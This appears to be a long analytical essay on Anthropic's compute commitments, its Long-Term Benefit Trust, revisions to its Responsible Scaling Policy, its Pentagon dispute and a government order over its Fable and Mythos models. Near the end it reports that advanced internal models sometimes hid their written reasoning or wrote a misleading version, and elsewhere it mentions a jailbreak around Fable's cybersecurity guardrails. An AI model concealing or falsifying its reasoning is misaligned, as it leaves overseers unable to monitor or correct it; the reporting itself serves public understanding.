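| Supplier | Commitment |
|---|---|
| SpaceX | $121 billion |
| Google | $115 billion, plus $125 billion to $150 billion more |
| Amazon | $110 billion |
| Microsoft | $45 billion |
| Nscale | $45 billion |
| Lambda | $41 billion |
| Broadcom (chip leasing) | $161 billion |
| AMD (chips) | At least $20 billion |
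| Total | Up to $808 billion |

Other totals are lower. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, published the day before, Sebastian Herrera and Kahn (2026) counted at least $475 billion for cloud computing and as much as $750 billion with chip leases. The headline figure in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) is $441 billion. Kahn blames the filing, because its numbers are scattered over several places, cover different periods, and include both contracts that Anthropic can cancel and contracts that it can't. Even $475 billion is about seven years of revenue at the third quarter's pace.

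Herrera and Kahn mainly argue that Anthropic's customers have promised it very little in return. About 80% of first-half revenue, or $13.1 billion, came from enterprise customers who pay for what they use. Many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had customer contracts for about $10.8 billion of work it had yet to deliver. For each of those dollars, it has promised its cloud suppliers about $44. The comparison makes the position look worse than it is, since most customers who pay by use will keep paying without a contract. But Anthropic must pay much of its compute bill even if they stop and the capacity goes unused.

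This arrangement helped Anthropic while demand was rising. In the first half of 2025, the company spent about twice its revenue on compute. A year later it spent 55% of its revenue on compute. Zinner, citing the prospectus, explains that this was because revenue had grown faster than the cost of the capacity Anthropic had already committed to. Herrera and Kahn report that the cost of serving customers rose 135% while revenue rose 1,300%.

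If revenue falls in a slump, margins shrink because the bill does not fall with it. Margins can also shrink without a slump. Anthropic warns in the filing that it will have to book the cost of new data centers before they bring in their full revenue, and that competition could force it to lower its prices. Its adjusted margin had already dropped to 11% in the third quarter, according to Mowshowitz.

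Anthropic says in the S-1 that to pay for these commitments, "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly." It has been offering enterprise customers discounts for signing multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. To keep customers without such contracts, it has to keep its models good enough, which in practice means releasing new ones often. Mowshowitz partly blames the slower third quarter on models that people disliked and on a strong release from OpenAI.

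A delay for safety now costs much more than it did in 2022, when Anthropic held back the first Claude for about six months. At the second quarter's rate, six months of compute costs about $11 billion. Older models would still earn money during a delay, so Anthropic would lose less than that, but some customers might not wait. Anthropic is under the most pressure to cut precautions that do little for the customer, such as extra months of testing for dangers to the public.

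Anthropic is in no immediate danger of running out of money. Kedrosky counts $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before the public sale of shares. Kahn concludes that the filing can't show whether revenue will grow fast enough to cover the cost of compute, and the third-quarter results don't show that either.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's main protection against control by its investors is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company. The Trust holds a special class of stock that has no economic value but lets it elect a growing share of the seven-person board, and eventually a majority. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, the law requires its directors to weigh its mission alongside shareholders' returns. The trustees also advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions about AI's risks.

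In *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, Kahn (October 2026) reported on the newest trustee, Christopher Stubbs, who is best known for helping to show that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. Stubbs joined Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the Trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and these backgrounds support his view.

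One seat on the Trust was still empty because Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, had left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Kahn reports this without comment, but it bears on the trustees' independence, because trustees who can hope for a senior job at the company have a reason to stay on good terms with its management.

The headline on Kahn's article refers to "the trust that controls its board", which overstated the Trust's control at the time. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described the board as it stood that month. The Trust had the right to fill four of the seven seats but had left one vacant. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and one chosen by the preferred shareholders, and the chief executive could break a tie. The Trust could have restored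 its majority by filling the vacant seat. The agreement that governs the Trust is not public, but loops presumes that it lets some large majority of shareholders dissolve the Trust.

According to Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1 filed for the stock-market listing, the founders hold a special class of share, Class F, that will let them largely run Anthropic for as long as enough of them stay. The founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, which would be in charge only after enough founders leave. Kahn refers in general terms to critics who complain that the founders' extra votes and the Trust together leave public shareholders with little say. That is an advantage for someone worried about investors pushing Anthropic to take risks, but it does not protect against the founders making a bad decision themselves.

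The voting rules also do not affect the compute contracts. Amazon and Google did not need board seats to sell Anthropic more than $200 billion of capacity, and a board chosen entirely by the Trust would still need revenue from customers to pay for it.

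## Safety commitments under pressure: the scaling policy and the Pentagon

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause development whenever its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The same day, Amodei met Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, in Washington, but they did not agree on the limits Anthropic sets on military use of Claude. Anthropic kept those limits, although it risked losing far more than one contract.

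### The 2023 policy

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, two months after Amodei's stage interview with Kahn. The policy covers only catastrophic risks, which Anthropic (2023) defined as those where an AI model directly causes devastation on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which Anthropic based loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Each level paired a capability threshold with a set of safeguards.

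| Level | Capability | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Obviously no risk of catastrophe, as with a chess program | None |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to be useful (Claude 2 in 2023) | Basic security, rules against misuse, tests for signs of ASL-3 |
| ASL-3 | A substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse, or limited ability to act autonomously | Security that non-state attackers are unlikely to defeat, and intensive attacks by expert testers before release |
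| ASL-4 and above | For Anthropic to define before training an ASL-3 model | For Anthropic to define |

Anthropic's staff were to test a model for the next level's dangerous abilities every three months, and also whenever its effective compute (training compute, adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold. They designed the tests to give a warning before a model became dangerous. If a model set off the warning and the next level's safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, but a pause is harder to afford now that Anthropic has large fixed bills for compute.

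In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that a catastrophic risk from another company's model would not make the same risk acceptable in its own. It could imagine loosening its scaling policy substantially in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state racing toward imminent catastrophe, but only after consulting governments.

Anthropic revised several details of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as its models approached ASL-3, according to the change log in version 3.0 (2026). In October 2024 it doubled the interval between full rounds of testing to six months, because frequent rounds had left too little time to improve the tests. In March 2025 it dropped the promise to define each new level in advance. On May 14, 2025, it decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders, and later that month it activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. None of these revisions removed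 the promise to pause.

### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 removed that promise. Anthropic no longer promises to keep the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what other developers do. It now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit" to following the recommendations on its own. It also stopped listing required safeguards for future levels, and instead recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that their models are safe.

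Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections, including its screening of requests about chemical and biological weapons. It also kept the post of Responsible Scaling Officer and a channel for staff to report violations. The board still has to approve changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

Most of the additions concern disclosure. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that explains why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. It must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it describes as public targets rather than "hard commitments". If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report.

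The terms about competitors cover three situations:

- Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay if it has to.
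- One competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. It will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

Under these terms, Anthropic has not promised to delay if several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless, which is the situation that most resembles the present. The bar for "highly capable" is also very high. In version 3.0, the phrase meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one.

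Kahn did not mention the policy in his December 2025 profile. He discussed the revision the day after it appeared, in one paragraph of *In its fight with the Pentagon* (Kahn, 2026). He wrote that Anthropic had dropped a commitment never to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safety controls, and that the new policy "simply commits Anthropic to matching or surpassing" its competitors' safety efforts. He also reported that Anthropic would delay a dangerous model if it had a clear lead. He was right that Anthropic had dropped the commitment, but its promise to match competitors is narrower than his summary suggests, because it applies only if all the relevant competitors are careful. He also left out the Risk Reports and the Roadmap.

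### Was it a broken promise?

Kahn presented the change as evidence that Anthropic sometimes puts "pragmatism and commercial imperatives ahead of high-minded principles". He quoted Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's head of research, who had told Time that "unilateral commitments" made no sense if "competitors are blazing ahead". Kaplan came close to conceding this charge, since the original policy was supposed to hold whatever competitors did.

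Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the revision in a post. First, the capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Claude now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer use them to show that the risk was low, but they did not show that it was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available by the time they ended. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the safeguards for higher levels, such as security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

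Its central argument is that pausing alone might make the world less safe. If Anthropic stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the strongest models. This depends on whether Anthropic's presence at the frontier reduces risk by more than its own models add, and nobody has a good way to measure either. Every other developer can also make the same argument, and if each refuses to pause until the rest do, none will pause.

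Anthropic also replies that the RSP was always meant to be a "living document". It did say so in 2023, and the policy included a procedure for amendments. But Anthropic expected most updates to be incremental, and the only large loosening it described was for an emergency. In version 3.0, it acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses and others race ahead, "has not yet arisen". So Anthropic gave up the promise before it had to choose between pausing and staying competitive. Changing a promise openly is better than breaking it later, but a promise gives outsiders little assurance if a company can withdraw it when keeping it looks likely to hurt its business.

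GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance, gives a mixed assessment in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It would rather a company be honest about its constraints than make commitments it won't follow. It values the new reports, though they rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself, and it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

Anthropic has since amended the policy four times. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, says that the company would "strongly consider pausing" even in situations that the policy's terms about competitors do not cover. The Trust can now demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. But Anthropic now has to show unredacted reports to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance. It must also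 disclose when it redacts the public version.

Anthropic also rewrote the definition of "highly capable". A model now qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. Much faster research would not meet the second test if other obstacles kept overall progress steady. The terms about competitors include promises to delay, but these apply only to models that meet the definition, so a model could be very dangerous in other ways without triggering them.

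The Roadmap has produced at least one concrete result. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October the company finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks, ahead of a January 2027 deadline. The system was meant to do at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders to find flaws. Anthropic both set this goal and judged whether it had met it.

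### The Pentagon's ultimatum

Anthropic's contracts with the military prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance or in lethal autonomous weapons, which can decide to attack without human intervention. Kahn reported that Hegseth wanted Anthropic to replace both limits with permission to use Claude for "any lawful purpose". He gave the company until Friday, February 27, to agree. He threatened that if it refused, he would cancel its $200 million contract and label it a supply-chain risk, which would bar companies that do business with his department from using Claude.

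Anthropic could survive losing a $200 million contract, but the label was a more serious threat because many of its enterprise customers also sell to the military. Kahn wrote that the label could "eviscerate" the company's growth just as it was considering a stock-market listing.

Hegseth had a reasonable case against the limits themselves. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, pointed out that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military a fighter jet and then tell it which missions to fly. Military leaders, unlike Amodei, answer to an elected government, and they would still have had to obey the law under the "any lawful purpose" terms. Other AI companies had accepted those terms, and Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) said this limited Anthropic's bargaining power.

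Rozenshtein thought Congress, rather than the Pentagon alone, should set the rules for military AI, because a defense secretary and a chief executive were settling them in private with no democratic input. On that view, both Anthropic's limits and Hegseth's demand were poor substitutes for a law.

Hegseth's threats were harder to defend than his position on the limits. Besides the supply-chain label, he raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make Anthropic supply an unrestricted version of Claude. Dean Ball, who had helped draft the Trump administration's AI plan, called the combination "incoherent". The label implies that a product is too risky to use, while invoking the act would imply that the same product is essential.

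The dispute followed months of political attacks. David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, had accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". He meant that it exaggerated the dangers of AI to win rules that only a few large companies could easily follow. Amodei called such views "inaccurate". The charge is hard to refute completely, because a company can believe its warnings and still benefit from the rules it asks for. But version 3.0 of the RSP recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens, which counts against the claim that Anthropic is trying to shut them out.

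Kahn did not predict what Anthropic would do. He thought principle might be unusually important to its employees, and some commentators expected resignations if it gave in. He also cited Helen Toner, CSET's interim director and a former OpenAI board member, who suggested that Anthropic might worry about setting a bad example for future versions of Claude, which learn about themselves partly from news coverage.

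On the other side, he offered two precedents for compromise, the revision of the RSP and the $1.5 billion settlement with authors whose pirated books Anthropic had used. The settlement is a weak precedent. Anthropic reached it after a ruling that exposed the company to tens of billions of dollars in damages, so it shows only that Anthropic will pay to avoid a much larger loss in court.

Anthropic refused Hegseth's terms, the government applied the label, and OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon. In June, Kahn called the label an "arbitrary and capricious" use of power against a company that had broken no law. Anthropic's valuation had more than doubled by May, with no sign of the commercial damage he had feared.

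Anthropic stood firm on the contract limits but gave way on the RSP, and differences between the two commitments may explain why. The contract limits named two uses, so it was easy to tell whether Anthropic had kept them, and keeping them did not slow its research. A promise to pause depends on uncertain tests, and by keeping it the company could lose its place among the leading developers. Anthropic's resistance to Hegseth is therefore good evidence that it will give up revenue and risk retaliation for a principle, but weaker evidence that it would stop training a model while its competitors continued.

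### The order on Fable and Mythos

The government next barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Fable and Mythos, its most powerful models, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including some of Anthropic's own employees, so the company disabled both models for all users late on Friday, June 12.

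Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way around some of Fable's cybersecurity guardrails, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the White House about it. In *Decision on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* (Kahn, 2026), Kahn dismissed theories that Amazon had acted for commercial reasons but thought the company still owed an explanation. Many security experts disputed the government's account, saying the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. More than 100 experts signed a letter calling Fable and Mythos essential for defenders.

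Some critics were pleased. They accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing", or advertising its models by stressing how dangerous they are, and thought the government had taken the company at its word. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun endorsed this view, which is a hostile version of Kahn's argument that safety attracts customers. Others thought Anthropic was sincere but might have been reckless to release Fable with guardrails that were too weak.

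Kahn mainly argued that the United States now had an "ad hoc and opaque" mandatory licensing system for frontier AI and would not admit it. He quoted Ball, who said that "the requirements change constantly and are always a secret", and that in practice the rules were stricter for organizations the administration disliked. Only ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up voluntary testing of new models. Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional, quotes a clause stating that nothing in that section authorized mandatory licensing. In the spring, Sacks had contrasted OpenAI's openness with Anthropic's more restrictive approach to releasing Mythos.

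Anthropic's critics found its complaint ironic, because Amodei had called for an agency to license frontier models, much as the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. Kahn sided with Anthropic, which had asked for a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". He thought it had received the opposite.

"Licensing" was a slightly loose description in mid-June, because a license is permission a company needs before it releases a product, and the government acted after Fable's release. The description fit better on June 26, when OpenAI said it was withholding the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, as Kahn (2026) reported. Although this was formally a request, OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that released a model the government objected to.

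The same day, the government relaxed its controls on Mythos, and on June 30 it lifted those on Fable. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). Kahn argued in *Anthropic's Fable model is back* (2026) that the damage would last, because customers had learned that they could lose access to an American model overnight. More of them were considering open-source models, although the most capable ones were Chinese. He also raised the possibility that Anthropic could have avoided the crisis with a different political strategy. If so, the episode is better evidence of Anthropic's relations with the administration than of Fable's safety.

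### Doubts inside the company

By November, some of the pressure to hold models back was coming from the companies' own employees. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), Madison Mills of Axios reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Her more than two dozen sources said the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Researchers check a model partly by reading the reasoning it writes out before it acts, but the sources said the most advanced models sometimes hid that reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it.

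Some sources thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. There was also debate about keeping the strongest models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back "even when it costs us". The report does not show how common these doubts are at Anthropic, because the sources are anonymous and Mills often describes the two companies together.

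Amodei had already called in September for AI companies to slow down, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Six days after the Axios report, he described what Anthropic had done to slow its own work. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks. The delay was meant to give Anthropic time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and Amodei said no security incident had prompted it. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

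Anthropic took these steps without waiting for its competitors, nine months after arguing that pausing alone could make the world less safe. The two positions are compatible, because a company can delay briefly without losing its place at the frontier. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he still rejected stopping or pausing AI development altogether as "infeasible and undesirable", though he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

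He said Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary. Under the current RSP, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a model's risks are acceptable, unless the case rests heavily on comparisons with competitors. Some of the employees who spoke to Axios feared that executives would choose profits over safety.
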